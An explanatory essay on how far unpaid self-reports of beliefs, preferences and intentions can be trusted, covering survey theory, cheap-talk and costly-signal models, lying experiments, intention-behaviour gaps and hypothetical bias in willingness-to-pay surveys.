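# How far self-reported beliefs, preferences and reasons can be trusted when honest answers earn nothing

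## What a self-report measures and where it can fail

A self-report is an agent's statement of what it believes, prefers, intends, feels or did, which someone else uses as data about that state or act. Opinion polls, market research and psychological questionnaires all rely on self-reports, and researchers now ask language models similar questions. What respondents say usually doesn't affect what they gain or lose. A person who tells a pollster that unemployment rose last year receives the same fee, or none, whether or not they are right. Game theorists call such messages cheap talk. These reports can still be accurate, and how far to trust one depends on what kind of state it describes and on what could have made the answer differ from that state.

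### Belief, preference and intention

Nobody observes a belief directly. Philosophers use the word for anything a person takes to be true, including things the person isn't thinking about at the moment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) describes one traditional account, on which believing something means being ready to act as though it were so. Someone who believes that a hurricane is coming boards up the windows, stocks up on provisions and, if a neighbour asks, says that a hurricane is coming. The statement is one sign of the belief, and it appears only if the believer understands the question and wants to reveal the opinion. The encyclopedia gives the example of a Muscovite in 1937 who thinks Stalin's purges are wrong but keeps the thought private. Other philosophers hold that a belief is a representation stored in the mind, but researchers who agree still have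 to infer what is stored from what people say and do.

To prefer something is to rank it above something else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) contrasts this with desiring something or calling it good, which involve only one item. An intention for the future also involves commitment. A diner may want the cake more than anything else on the menu and still not have settled on ordering it. People can also intend to do something before they have done anything others could observe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) gives the example of a reviewer who intends to write about a book but has not yet opened it. At that stage, the reviewer's word may be the only evidence of the intention.

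Even a sincere statement of intention needs careful interpretation. The psychologists Martin Fishbein and Icek Ajzen held that a properly measured intention should always predict behaviour unless the person changes their mind first. In 1966 the economist Thomas Juster proposed a looser interpretation, which Manski (2004) takes up in *Measuring Expectations*. On this view, people who say they intend to buy a car mean that they are likely enough to buy one for "yes" to be a better answer than "no". If a hundred households each had a 40 per cent chance of buying a car this year, all of them would answer "no" and about forty would buy one, even though every household had answered truthfully. Juster later asked for probabilities instead and found that they predicted purchases better than yes-or-no intentions did.

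### Stated and revealed preference

A stated preference is what an agent says it would choose or value when the answer has no consequences for it. A revealed preference is one inferred from choices that do have consequences. The second idea goes back to Paul Samuelson, who proposed in 1938 that economists define preference through choice and drop mental states from the theory. Samuelson showed that what a shopper buys at some combinations of prices and income limits what the shopper can consistently buy at others.

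Most economists did not fully accept his view, but the argument over what a preference is remains unsettled. Dietrich and List (2012), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, describe behaviourism as the view that preferences and beliefs merely redescribe people's behaviour. They defend mentalism, the view that these states are as real as electrons. A behaviourist can treat a survey answer as behaviour, while a mentalist can also treat it as testimony from someone with a privileged view of the state.

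For decades economists preferred not to rely on self-reports, and their students learned that a good economist "believes what people do, not what they say" (Manski 2017, *Survey Measurement of Probabilistic Macroeconomic Expectations*). An earlier paper by Manski examined the scientific basis for this rule and found it meager. In 1946 Fritz Machlup had criticised interviews that asked businessmen about their costs and revenues. Several studies in the 1950s and early 1960s then found that households' verbal assessments of their finances did little to predict what they bought. Economists concluded that all data on expectations were suspect, although a committee advising the Federal Reserve, which otherwise doubted subjective data, had made an exception for purchase intentions. This resistance has weakened since about 1990. Large surveys now ask people for the percentage chance that they will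 lose a job or be a victim of crime, and respondents answer these questions as readily as those that ask for an answer in words.

The rule also relies too heavily on choices. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or refuses. If the other refuses, both get nothing. Proposers often offer half, and experimenters have taken this as evidence that they value fairness. Manski worked out the best offer for six hypothetical proposers, combining two sets of preferences with three sets of beliefs about which offers the other player would accept. Four of the six offer half, but two of those four care only about their own money and offer half because they expect lower offers to be refused too often. The choice alone cannot distinguish these two from proposers who value fairness, but asking what they expected might.

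Manners can distort a choice as well. A dinner guest who likes apples declines the last one in the bowl, but takes the apple if the bowl also holds an orange. An observer who inferred her tastes from the first choice would conclude that she prefers no dessert to an apple.

### Access, effort and candour

A self-report can differ from the state it describes for three reasons. In a failure of access, the respondent cannot observe the state. In a failure of effort, the respondent could work out the answer but does not do so carefully. In a failure of candour, the respondent knows the answer but says something else.

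A commuter fills in a questionnaire about driving. Asked how many days he drove last month, he writes "20" because it is a round number near the truth, though his calendar would have shown 17. Asked whether he ever drives after drinking, he remembers two occasions and ticks "never". Asked why he drives when the train is faster, he writes that he values the flexibility. That may be true, or he may drive out of habit and have supplied a plausible reason, in which case he could not have found the true one by being more honest or concentrating harder. Psychologists use "introspective access" to mean a way of knowing one's own states that an outside observer lacks. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in 1977 that people often have no such access to the causes of their choices.

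A wrong answer does not reveal its cause. Official records can show that a respondent did not vote, but not whether a false claim to have voted came from bad memory, haste or embarrassment. The remedy depends on the cause. A promise of anonymity, for example, may help with embarrassment but not with a forgotten fact. Some discrepancies come from the wording of the answer options rather than from the respondent. People attach different probabilities to a phrase such as "very likely", as Manski points out, so two workers with the same fear of losing their jobs can sincerely tick different boxes.

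### Answers made up on the spot, and answers as acts

Judging whether a self-report is accurate assumes that there is a settled state for it to match. Survey researchers have good reason to doubt this, because the same people give different answers to the same question some months apart, and small changes in a questionnaire change the results. In *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*, Zaller and Feldman (1992) explained both findings by dropping the assumption that most people hold opinions as specific as the questions. They argued that most people have conflicting views on most political issues and answer from whatever ideas are at the top of their heads at that moment. Someone who worries about both taxes and hospitals may oppose new spending after a question about taxes and favour it after a question about hospitals. Both answers are honest, and greater effort would not necessarily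 uncover a single correct one.

Answers that respondents form on the spot can still be informative. When Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser asked Americans about a proposal that hardly anyone could have heard of, a fair number answered anyway, based on their attitude to the wider issue they thought it involved. Their answers were therefore not random, and although they were poor evidence of opinion on the proposal, they were better evidence of attitudes to that issue.

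Neblo, Minozzi and Green, in *How We Do Things with Surveys*, think that even this account makes respondents too passive. They liken the older theory, in which a person retrieves a stored answer, to a vending machine, and Zaller's theory to the arcade game in which a claw pulls prizes from a heap. In both, the respondent only reacts to the researcher. Their alternative draws on the philosopher J. L. Austin, who pointed out that people use words to promise, greet and insult as well as to describe. Respondents likewise tick a box for a purpose, which may be to report a belief but may also be, for example, to show loyalty to a group or to mock a researcher whose questions seem silly.

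Their best example is voting. Surveys consistently overstate turnout, and the people most likely to vote, such as graduates, are also the most likely to say they voted when they didn't. A wish to seem like the kind of person who votes would explain this pattern, but random forgetting would not. Neblo and colleagues imagine a citizen who crashes her car while rushing to the polls and later tells an interviewer that she voted. Her answer is false, but it may fairly reflect her civic commitment, which is often what the researcher wanted to know.

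One objection to the theory is that most people answer surveys quickly, without any strategy. The reply is that people can perform an act without deciding to, as they do when they say hello. That seems right, but it makes the theory harder to test, since it is difficult to establish from outside a purpose the respondent never considered. One proposed remedy is to ask respondents afterwards whether they were reporting a view or trying to accomplish something else, but their answers would also be self-reports. The theory also doesn't make the turnout figure reliable, and Neblo and colleagues agree that records of behaviour are better than self-reports for learning what people did. Their more useful advice is to decide which act a question invites. A respondent can candidly give different answers to "What do you personally believe about immigration levels?" and "What position on immigration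 would you publicly defend?"

### An illustrative model

A small model illustrates how candour, payment and access interact. Its numbers were chosen for easy arithmetic, not estimated from data.

Suppose a respondent thinks there is a chance of b per cent that unemployment rose last year, and reports r. Each point of exaggeration brings a gain of v, perhaps the pleasure of making a disliked government look bad. Moving away from b also has a cost, which grows with the square of the distance. Part of that cost, k, is the respondent's own dislike of lying. The other part, s, is the researcher's payment for accuracy. The respondent's net gain is

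v(r − b) − (k + s)(r − b)²

One more point of exaggeration adds v and costs 2(k + s)(r − b). The best report is the one at which these are equal:

r = b + v / (2(k + s))

Let b = 50, v = 2 and k = 0.1. Without payment, the best report is 60. A payment of s = 0.1 doubles the penalty for straying from b, which halves the exaggeration from 10 to 5 and lowers the best report to 55.

The report is costless, in the sense used here, whenever s is zero. A costless report can still be accurate, because v and k are the respondent's own feelings and affect the answer whether or not anyone pays. If k is 1 instead of 0.1, the unpaid report is 51, closer to the truth than the paid report of the less scrupulous respondent. If v is zero, even a slight dislike of lying makes 50 the best answer. If v, k and s are all zero, every answer is equally good for the respondent, so the report need not reflect the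 belief.

The researcher cannot see b, so the payment has to depend on something else. One way is to deduct money in proportion to the squared gap between r and the outcome, counting the outcome as 100 if unemployment rose and 0 if it did not. Given the respondent's belief, the expected deduction is smallest when r equals b. This makes the procedure incentive-compatible, meaning that respondents do best by reporting truthfully, for someone who cares only about the money. A respondent with v = 2 and k = 0.1 still exaggerates, since raising s to 0.9 lowers the report to 51, which is above the respondent's belief of 50.

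Paying respondents to report accurate beliefs about their own choices can also change those choices. A quiz-taker who earns enough for stating her confidence accurately could pick an answer she knows is wrong, report zero confidence and collect the full accuracy payment. Pęski and Stewart (2025), in *Nondistortionary belief elicitation*, therefore also require that the payment leave the best choices in the original task unchanged.

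No payment can fix a failure of access, where respondents sincerely misjudge their own state. Suppose the true value of that state is 70 and the respondent believes it is 50. A very large s brings the report to 50, which is still 20 points off. With the earlier numbers, the unpaid report of 60 was closer to the truth than the paid report of 55, because the exaggeration happened to offset part of the mistake. For a question about motives, there may be no outcome to pay against. The formula also leaves out effort, because it takes b as given; a careless respondent might work out a better b if paid.

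*Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics* (Bullock, Gerber and colleagues, 2013) presents a related model, then reports experiments in which small payments narrowed the gap between Democrats' and Republicans' answers to factual questions. In the model, a respondent chooses between two answers. The value of each is (1 + I) times the probability that it is true, plus a bonus c if it flatters the respondent's party. The 1 is the value of honesty, I is the payment and c is the pleasure of cheering for the party, so honesty and payment add up just as k and s do. A Democrat who thinks the pro-Democratic answer has a probability p of being true will choose it when c is at least (1 + I)(1 − 2p). With p = 0.3, that threshold is 0.4 without payment and 0.8 with I = 1. A Democrat whose c is 0.6 therefore gives the party's answer when unpaid but switches to the other answer when I = 1.

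At p = 0.5 the threshold is zero whatever the payment, so money does not change the answer of someone who has no idea. In the sliding-scale model, the effect of payment does not depend on b: with v = 2 and k = 0.1, a payment of s = 0.1 reduces the exaggeration by five points whether b is 50 or 80. The models differ because an unsure respondent can say 50 on a scale but has no honest way to express doubt with two boxes. A paid "don't know" option gives her a way to do so. With the values that Bullock and colleagues use for illustration, "don't know" is worth 1.25 to the undecided Democrat and the party's answer is worth 1 + c, so she admits ignorance if c is below 0.25. If a gap between the parties remains when only correct answers are paid, it could reflect a real difference in belief, a strong taste for cheering, or uncertainty on both sides.

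## What a costless statement of intention proves

Most people who intend to vote will say so if a pollster asks, but so will many people who don't intend to. Saying yes is evidence of an intention to vote only to the extent that people who have that intention say yes more often than people who lack it. If both groups said yes equally often, the pollster would learn nothing from the answer, however honest the speaker sounded.

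If 100 of 200 people intend to act, and 90 per cent of those who intend to and 60 per cent of those who don't say "I will", then 90 of the 150 people who say it have the intention. Hearing the statement therefore raises the probability of intention from 50 per cent to only 60. Not hearing it is more informative, because only 10 of the 50 people who don't say it intend to act, which lowers the probability to 20 per cent. Under Bayes' theorem, the statement multiplies the prior odds by the ratio of the two rates, here 90/60 or 1.5, so a listener who began at 10 per cent would reach only 14. Hearing the same person repeat the statement adds little, because whatever produced it the first time probably produced the repetitions.

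In practice, a stated intention can be even weaker evidence. Before New Jersey's 2009 election, callers asked about 13,000 people whether they planned to vote. Rogers and Aida (2013) compared the answers with public records in *Vote Self-Prediction Hardly Predicts Who Will Vote, and Is (Misleadingly) Unbiased*. Their figures imply that about 73 per cent of those who voted had said yes, as had about 61 per cent of those who didn't. Turnout was 41.5 per cent overall, 45.8 per cent among those who said yes and 29.3 per cent among those who said no. The callers had picked people whose turnout was hard to predict, namely Black and Hispanic voters who had voted in 2008 but not in 2006.

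### Cheap talk

Costless statements can carry information even when the speaker has a reason to mislead. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) provides the standard model. In it, a sender knows something that a receiver does not, and sends a costless message. The receiver then chooses an action that affects them both.

In a simple example, a union leader knows the chance, t, that her members will strike. The employer knows only that t is equally likely to be any value between 0 and 1. He wants to make a concession, a, that matches t, so his loss is (a − t)². The leader wants a concession that exceeds t by b, her bias, so her loss is (a − t − b)². Here b is 1/20, or five percentage points.

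If the employer believed every figure, a leader who knew the chance was 40 per cent would report 45 and get exactly the concession she wanted. An employer who expected this would subtract five points, and the leader would then add five more. The employer therefore can't rely on exact figures, because the leader always gains by shifting hers a little.

Rough messages can survive, because the smallest available exaggeration may be too big to be worth making. Suppose the leader has a few phrases, each of which both sides understand to cover a range of t. When the employer hears one, his best response is the midpoint of its range. A leader at the boundary between two ranges must find the two midpoints equally good, so her ideal concession has to lie exactly halfway between them. If the boundaries are t₀ = 0, t₁, t₂ and so on up to 1, this means

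tᵢ + b = ½[(tᵢ₋₁ + tᵢ)/2 + (tᵢ + tᵢ₊₁)/2]

which rearranges to

tᵢ₊₁ − tᵢ = (tᵢ − tᵢ₋₁) + 4b

Each range is therefore wider than the one below it by 4b. If the first has width w, then N ranges have a total width of Nw + 2N(N − 1)b, which must equal 1. Since w has to be positive, N messages are possible only if

2N(N − 1)b < 1

With b = 1/20, the left-hand side is 0.6 for three messages and 1.2 for four, so the leader can use at most three. The widths are about 0.13, 0.33 and 0.53, so the cut-offs are about 0.13 and 0.47. She can tell the employer that a strike is unlikely, possible or likely, and he responds with concessions of about 0.07, 0.30 and 0.73. The strongest warning is the least precise because it covers more than half of all cases.

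Even so, the three phrases cut the employer's average squared error by about four-fifths, from 0.083 to 0.016. Once the bias b reaches 1/4, only one message is possible and he learns nothing. Whatever the bias, he also learns nothing if he ignores what the leader says, since she then has no reason to make her words informative. Crawford and Sobel showed that before the sender learns the facts, both parties prefer the equilibrium with the most messages. If they use that equilibrium, the receiver does better as their interests converge. Kono and Kandori (2021) found and corrected errors in the proof that these equilibria exist, but the theorem still holds.

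The model fails if the leader wants the largest possible concession whatever the chance of a strike, because she will then always choose the phrase that wins the most, and the employer will ignore what she says.

### Costly signals

A government that wants a rival to back down has a reason to declare that it will fight, whether or not it would. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguishes two ways leaders can make such declarations credible. They can tie their hands by making a public commitment that voters at home will punish them for abandoning. They can also sink costs, for example by mobilising troops, which is expensive whether or not they then fight.

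A leader who ties their hands loses little if they mean to follow through, but a lot if they are bluffing. Mobilisation costs both kinds of leader the same, but only one who cares enough about the dispute will think it worthwhile. Either way, fewer bluffers send the signal. In the opening example, if a cost reduced the share of bluffers who say "I will" from 60 to 10 per cent and left the share of sincere speakers who say it at 90, hearing "I will" would raise the probability from 50 per cent to 90 instead of 60.

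In the equilibria of Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal. They do better on average by tying their hands, but this also raises the risk of war, since a leader who has made it harder to back down may have to fight if the rival doesn't yield. The commitment can therefore create the intention the leader announces. Reiter (2025) recounts in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility* that in the 1950s the economist Thomas Schelling suggested tied hands as a way for the United States to make its threats believable. In experiments reported in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, Quek found that both of Fearon's mechanisms improved credibility when the costs were high.

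Courts also treat a statement differently when making it could harm the speaker. American courts generally exclude hearsay, a statement made outside the courtroom and offered to prove what it asserts. The Federal Rules of Evidence make an exception for statements against interest. If the speaker cannot testify, a court may admit a remark so damaging to their finances or legal position that a reasonable person would have made it only if they believed it. In *Williamson v. United States* (1994), a man caught with cocaine told investigators that he was carrying it for someone else. The Supreme Court held that the exception covers only the parts of a confession that harm the speaker, since blaming another person may help him. The reasoning also fails when an admission does the speaker no harm or earns a reward, as may be the case for a language model trained to admit misconduct.

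A separate exception to the hearsay rule covers statements about the speaker's present state of mind, including intentions, even if the speaker loses nothing by making them. The leading case, *Mutual Life Insurance Company v. Hillmon* (1892), turned on the identity of a man who had died in Kansas. A woman claiming on John Hillmon's life insurance said the dead man was Hillmon, her husband. The insurers said he was Frederick Walters, who had written home that he was about to travel with Hillmon. The Supreme Court ruled that the jury should have heard the letters, because they were evidence that Walters meant to go, which made it more likely that he went, though they didn't prove it. The exception is justified partly because people don't have to remember anything to state what they now intend. They can still lie, and the jury has to decide how much weight to give the statement.

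### Honesty when lying pays

The union leader in the cheap-talk model has no objection to lying. According to *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, most theories of direct communication either make this assumption or treat lying as impossible. Experiments suggest that people have some reluctance to lie but sometimes do.

In the best-known design, which Urs Fischbacher and Franziska Föllmi-Heusi introduced, each participant rolls a die in private and reports the number. A report of 1 to 5 earns that many Swiss francs, and a 6 earns nothing, so a participant who cares only about money should always report a 5. The experimenters can't identify individual liars, but they can compare how often a group reports each number with how often a fair die should produce it.

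Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond (2016), in *Preferences for Truth-telling*, combined 90 studies of this kind, covering 44,390 people in 47 countries. They put the results on a scale where 0 is the average report expected from an honest group and 1 means everyone claims the maximum. The average result was 0.234, so participants gave up about three-quarters of what they could have gained by lying. In the die game, they would earn about 3.09 francs on average, compared with 2.50 for an honest group and 5 if everyone claimed the maximum.

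These results also show that an unverifiable claim can be informative. Suppose that only heads pays, that nobody lies to earn less, and that a group's reports have the same average, 0.234. Everyone who threw heads then reports heads, as do 23 per cent of those who threw tails. A claim of heads is therefore true about 81 per cent of the time, even though lying is profitable and undetectable.

The size of the reward made almost no difference. The most that participants could gain by misreporting ranged from a few cents to 50 dollars, and an extra dollar moved the average by no more than 0.005 in either direction. People also lied in moderation. In experiments with six outcomes, they claimed the second-best one more often than chance would predict, which makes sense if they wanted some extra money without looking like cheats. In new experiments, Abeler and colleagues found that people exaggerated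 less when a computer recorded the true draw, even though the record could not be used against anyone. They also found that people lied more when good outcomes were more common, which made claiming one less suspicious. They concluded that people care about both being honest and seeming honest.

*The truth about lies*, a meta-analysis of 565 experiments, found that the size of the reward did affect dishonesty. It also included other tasks, such as games in which one player advises another, which may explain part of the disagreement. Neither result applies directly to intentions, because a die has already landed when the participant reports it, but someone who promises to do something can still make the promise true. Abeler and colleagues mention an experiment in which sending a promise affected what the sender then did, so it was unclear whether the promise was truthful when made.

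### How well intentions predict acts

Declared intentions predict behaviour. Sheeran and Webb (2016), in *The Intention–Behavior Gap*, report an average correlation of 0.53 between intentions and later acts, from analyses covering 422 studies. Intentions therefore account for about 28 per cent of the variation in behaviour (0.53 squared). For exercise, Yang, Li and Liu (2025), in *Inconsistency between words and deeds*, put the correlation at 0.41, or about 17 per cent of the variation. Some of this association probably reflects habits and circumstances that shape both intentions and behaviour. In experiments that produced medium-to-large changes in people's intentions, behaviour changed by only 0.36 standard deviations.

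Another way to measure the gap is to count the people who fail to follow through. *Beyond the cross-section* (Jekauc, Voelkle and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that 46 per cent of people who intended to exercise did not do so. It also points out that careless measurement can exaggerate the gap, as when a study asks whether people intend to exercise regularly over the next six months and then counts their minutes of exercise in a single week. Other researchers ignore the gap. *Expressing intentions is not climate action* (Dablander, Lange and colleagues, 2025) criticised a study of nearly 8,000 people for announcing in its title that interventions "motivate action" on climate change, although it had measured only intentions.

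Voting intentions are easier to check, because public records show who voted. Rogers and Aida checked 29,403 interviews from three American elections. In 2008, 13 per cent of those who said they were almost certain to vote had no record of voting, while more than half of those who said they would not vote did. In Wisconsin's 2011 recall elections, 17 per cent of the first group had no record of voting, and 40 per cent of the second group voted.

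Past voting predicted turnout better than stated intention did. In all three elections, regular voters who said they would stay at home turned out at a higher rate than people who had missed the last two comparable elections but said they would vote. In 2008 the rates were 76 and 65 per cent, although the first group had only 70 people. Stated intentions still added some information. Voting history alone explained 10.8 per cent of the variation in turnout that year, stated intentions alone explained 4.0 per cent, and the two together explained 12.3 per cent.

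People could have used their voting history to better predict whether they would vote, but reminding them of it didn't help. Callers in Wisconsin asked respondents whether they had voted in an election that April and whether they would vote in the next one. Half were asked about the April election first, and half were asked about it second. About 80 per cent correctly remembered whether they had voted. The two groups' predictions were almost equally accurate, at 80.4 and 80.3 per cent.

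### Insincerity and changes of mind

A turnout record can't show whether someone who told a caller he would vote, and then stayed at home, was lying. He may have meant it and changed his mind, or still have meant it on the day and been stuck at work. He may also have meant only that he was more likely than not to vote, as in Juster's reading of purchase intentions, in which case his statement was true even though he didn't vote.

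Callers can sometimes tell when someone who says they will vote is unlikely to do so. Rogers's *Unacquainted Callers Can Predict Which Citizens Will Vote* reports a study in which callers rated how likely people were to do what they said. Among people who said they would vote, those rated "100% likely" to do so were twice as likely to vote as those rated unlikely. A second study traced the callers' accuracy to non-verbal signs of uncertainty and deception. Events after the call cannot explain the difference in turnout, but the difference does not show how many people were lying, because callers were responding to uncertainty as well as deception.

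A wish to look good less easily explains why some people said they would not vote and then did, since saying no is unlikely to impress anyone. Some may have said no to get off the phone, and in the 2008 surveys that answer ended the interview. Others may have been expressing disgust with politics, or may have changed their minds when campaigners or friends urged them to vote.

Intentions change. Jekauc and colleagues cite two studies in which about half and 71 per cent of the variation in exercise intentions came from individuals changing their answers over time. Sheeran and Webb conclude that the stability of an intention is the best sign that someone will act on it. People also forget to do what they intended. In one experiment, 8 per cent of healthy young adults forgot after a delay of five seconds, and 24 per cent forgot when their attention was divided.

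Jekauc and colleagues recommend asking repeatedly about one specific act, such as whether someone intends to go to Friday's fitness class, every day from Monday to Friday. If the answer changes on Thursday, the person has probably changed their mind. If it stays the same and they don't turn up, they may have forgotten or run into an obstacle, but repeated questions can't rule out that they lied each time and never meant to go.

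### When asking changes the act

Asking about an intention may also change the behaviour it is supposed to predict. In one study, 26 per cent of students asked about their intentions to exercise reported exercising two months later, compared with 14 per cent of those not asked. Since the students reported their own exercise, some may have wanted to seem consistent with their stated intentions. In *The Impact of Asking Intention or Self-Prediction Questions on Subsequent Behavior*, Wood, Conner and colleagues (2015) combined 116 tests and found an average effect of 0.24 standard deviations. They found little support for two proposed explanations, discomfort at falling short of one's own prediction and the effect of having imagined the act beforehand.

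Later evidence points to a smaller effect, and possibly none. In *Asking questions changes health-related behavior*, Miles, Rodrigues and colleagues (2020) reviewed 43 randomised trials, with more than 100,000 participants, that asked about past behaviour and attitudes as well as intentions. The average effect was 0.06, and there were signs that disappointing results had gone unpublished. In the six trials whose researchers had registered their plans in advance, the estimate was −0.02, indistinguishable from zero; in the other 37 it was 0.09. In a separate experiment, researchers telephoned registered voters in a New England town and asked some of them to predict whether they would vote. This made no significant difference to turnout, according to *Self-Prophecy Effects and Voter Turnout in the United States*, a summary from the research centre J-PAL.

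The wording of a question may affect behaviour even where being asked it does not. In the New Jersey calls, some people were asked whether they planned to "vote" and others whether they planned to "be a voter". Rogers and Aida report that the "be a voter" wording, which emphasises identity, raised turnout by 1.2 percentage points. To check whether a survey has changed the behaviour it asks about, researchers can leave a random group unasked and compare what the two groups do. They need records of the behaviour, because questioning the unasked group would defeat the purpose.

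## Unpaid answers about what people would pay or choose

No record shows how much a cleaner river is worth to the people who live near it, so governments that want to weigh such benefits against their costs often rely on surveys. In a contingent valuation survey, the interviewer describes a good, explains how people would pay for it (through a tax or a donation, for instance), and asks how much the respondent would be willing to pay. Companies use similar surveys to price products they haven't finished developing.

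Hypothetical bias is the difference between what people say they would pay and what they pay when the same offer is real. Researchers usually express it as a ratio. If people say they would pay 15 dollars for something but actually pay 10, the ratio is 1.5.

Researchers can ask people what they would pay in several ways. Respondents state an amount in an open-ended question, choose one from a list on a payment card, or accept or reject a single price in a yes-or-no question. A referendum question is a yes-or-no question in which they vote on a project and the tax that would fund it. In conjoint analysis, which is common in marketing, respondents choose repeatedly among products that differ in price and other features, and the researcher uses those choices to work out the highest price at which they would buy.

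### Making the payment real

To measure the bias, researchers also need a version of the question in which people pay. They can't just charge people what they offer, because someone who would pay 6 for a mug would offer less to try to get it cheaply. The Becker-DeGroot-Marschak procedure, published in 1964, removes this incentive by setting the price independently of the bid. As Schmidt and Bijmolt explain in *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods* (2020), participants state the most they would pay, and the researcher then draws a price at random. Those who bid at least that price must buy at the price drawn, and the rest can't buy.

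Suppose the mug is worth 6 to a participant and the price is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10. If she bids 6, she buys 60 per cent of the time and gains 3 on average when she does, so her expected gain is 1.8. If she bids 8, she also buys when the price is between 6 and 8. This happens 20 per cent of the time and she then overpays by 1 on average, so the higher bid costs her 0.2. A bid of 4 also costs her 0.2, because she misses the chance to buy at prices between 4 and 6. For any bid x from 0 to 10, her expected gain is

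(6x − x²/2)/10 = 1.8 − (x − 6)²/20

which is highest when x is 6. The penalty for misreporting grows with the square of the error, as it did in the model of paid reports above, with s equal to 1/20. Small errors therefore cost very little. A bid of 7 loses her only 0.05, which may not be enough to make a careless participant think harder.

A Vickrey auction works similarly. The highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid, so when someone bids more than what the item is worth to them, the higher bid changes their result only if winning would mean overpaying.

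Neither method can be used until there is something to sell, and when the good is public, people asked for a real donation can leave the cost to others, so they may give less than the good is worth to them. *The criterion validity of willingness to pay methods* (Kanya, Sanghera and colleagues, 2019) describes a study of rainforest protection in which men said they would give $72.22 on average and gave $6.14, while women said $27.97 and gave $3.23. Some respondents may have been stating what the forest was worth to them, so the gap may not all be exaggeration.

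### How large the bias is

Four meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies, give very different figures. For *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation*, Murphy, Allen and colleagues found 59 studies and kept the 28 that measured both hypothetical and real values in money and used the same question format for each. Kanya and colleagues reviewed a wider set of 159 comparisons from 50 papers, on goods ranging from mosquito nets to nature conservation. They calculated their average from the 84 comparisons that reported means for both hypothetical and real values.

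Schmidt and Bijmolt covered 77 studies of private goods and services, which people buy for themselves. They dropped two extreme results with stated values about eight and nine times the real ones. *Factors Explaining Hypothetical Bias* (Atozou, Tamini and colleagues, 2020) analysed 462 observations from 87 studies, using a statistical model that allows for similarities between results from the same study.

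| Analysis | Comparisons | Mean ratio | Median or pooled ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Murphy and colleagues | 83 | 2.60 | 1.35 (median) |
| Kanya and colleagues | 84 | 3.2 | 1.79 (pooled, from 54 comparisons) |
| Atozou and colleagues | 462 | 2.11 | 1.41 (median) |
| Schmidt and Bijmolt | 115 | not given | 1.21 (pooled) |

Much of the disagreement comes from a few extreme results. The ten highest ratios in Murphy and colleagues' data average 10.3, while the other 73 average 1.54. If three studies found ratios of 1, 1 and 8, the mean would be 3.3 and the median 1. The pooled figures in the table are based on averaging the logarithms of the ratios, a method that would give 2 in this example. They also give more weight to more precise studies. Kanya and colleagues' pooled figure leaves out 30 comparisons because their precision could not be calculated.

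The medians describe a typical study better, but they don't provide a safe correction for a new one. A researcher who divided every stated value by 1.35 would still greatly overestimate the value of a good whose true ratio was 10. Murphy and colleagues looked for features the extreme cases shared and found no systematic pattern.

The bias does seem to grow with price. In their simplest model, the predicted ratio rises from 1.84 when people state a value of $7.18 to 2.59 when they state $26.55. Some of this could be an artefact, because a study with inflated answers will have both a high stated value and a high ratio. But Schmidt and Bijmolt also found more bias for more valuable products, and they measured value by real payments, which would tend to create the opposite artefact. One plausible explanation is that people can name a price they couldn't afford.

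### Types of good and question

A typical survey about a public good may be no more biased than one about a private good, even if some of the most extreme results come from public goods. Public goods have a reputation for producing more bias, and in Kanya and colleagues' review the mean ratio was 4.92 for purely public goods and 2.49 for purely private ones. But in the larger set that Atozou and colleagues assembled, the medians were almost the same, at 1.39 for public goods and 1.41 for private ones, and the type of good had no significant effect by itself. Some earlier meta-analyses found more bias for public goods, and one found more for private goods.

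The evidence on question formats is also mixed. Kanya and colleagues found a mean ratio of 5.10 for open-ended questions and 3.08 for yes-or-no questions. The ratios for payment cards and referendums were much lower, at 1.17 and 1.15, but each is based on only seven or eight comparisons. Murphy and colleagues also found less bias in formats that ask people to choose, perhaps because choosing reminds them of the alternatives. For consumer goods, however, Schmidt and Bijmolt found that conjoint analysis and similar indirect methods produced a bias about ten percentage points larger than direct questions did. Many marketing researchers had assumed that indirect methods were more accurate.

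These comparisons are hard to interpret because researchers don't assign formats to goods at random. They usually use referendums for public goods and Vickrey auctions for private ones, so an apparent effect of the format may be an effect of the good. In 39 of the 159 comparisons that Kanya and colleagues reviewed, the format also changed between the survey and the sale. One study asked an open-ended question in the survey and then held an auction for the real goods, so its two results could differ because of the payment, the auction or both. Atozou and colleagues found no significant effect of using the same format in both versions, which makes the change of format a less likely explanation for the overall bias.

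Researchers can even disagree about the same data. A 1987 study of strawberry sales concluded that survey answers matched what people bought. When Glenn Harrison and Elisabet Rutström re-examined the data, they found that stated values were on average 58 per cent higher than those shown by actual purchases.

### Attempts to correct the answers

One common remedy is a cheap-talk script. Before asking the question, the interviewer warns respondents that people tend to overstate what they would pay and asks them to answer as if they were really paying. Penn and Hu (2019), in *Cheap talk efficacy under potential and actual Hypothetical Bias*, combined 67 studies and found that such scripts lowered stated values by about 20 per cent on average.

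A script that lowers answers does not necessarily make them more accurate. A 20 per cent reduction would bring a ratio of 1.35 down to 1.08, close to the ideal of 1, but it would also turn a ratio of 10 into 8 and make an accurate answer 20 per cent too low. A perfect script would lower each person's answer by as much as they were exaggerating, and a general warning gives people little help in judging how much that is.

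In certainty correction, the researcher asks people who have said they would buy how sure they are, and counts only the confident ones as buyers. Suppose 60 out of 100 people say yes but only 40 would buy. If 40 of the 60 rate their certainty at 8 or more out of 10, a cut-off of 8 gives the right total. A cut-off of 7 might give 48, and a cut-off of 9 might give 30. Without a real sale to compare with, the researcher can't tell which cut-off is right.

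Atozou and colleagues' estimates imply that cheap-talk scripts reduce the ratio by about 25 per cent and certainty correction reduces it by about 47 per cent. The median ratio in studies that used no remedy was 1.58. Cheap-talk scripts would lower that to about 1.19, and certainty correction would lower it to about 0.83, which is too low. This rough calculation suggests that certainty correction can overcorrect.

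Nine of the studies that Murphy and colleagues collected tested a remedy against an uncorrected survey, and all nine found less bias with the remedy. Their median ratio fell from 2.66 to 1.18. But the uncorrected surveys were unusually biased, so the remedies had more bias to remove than they would in a typical survey.

### Surveys with consequences

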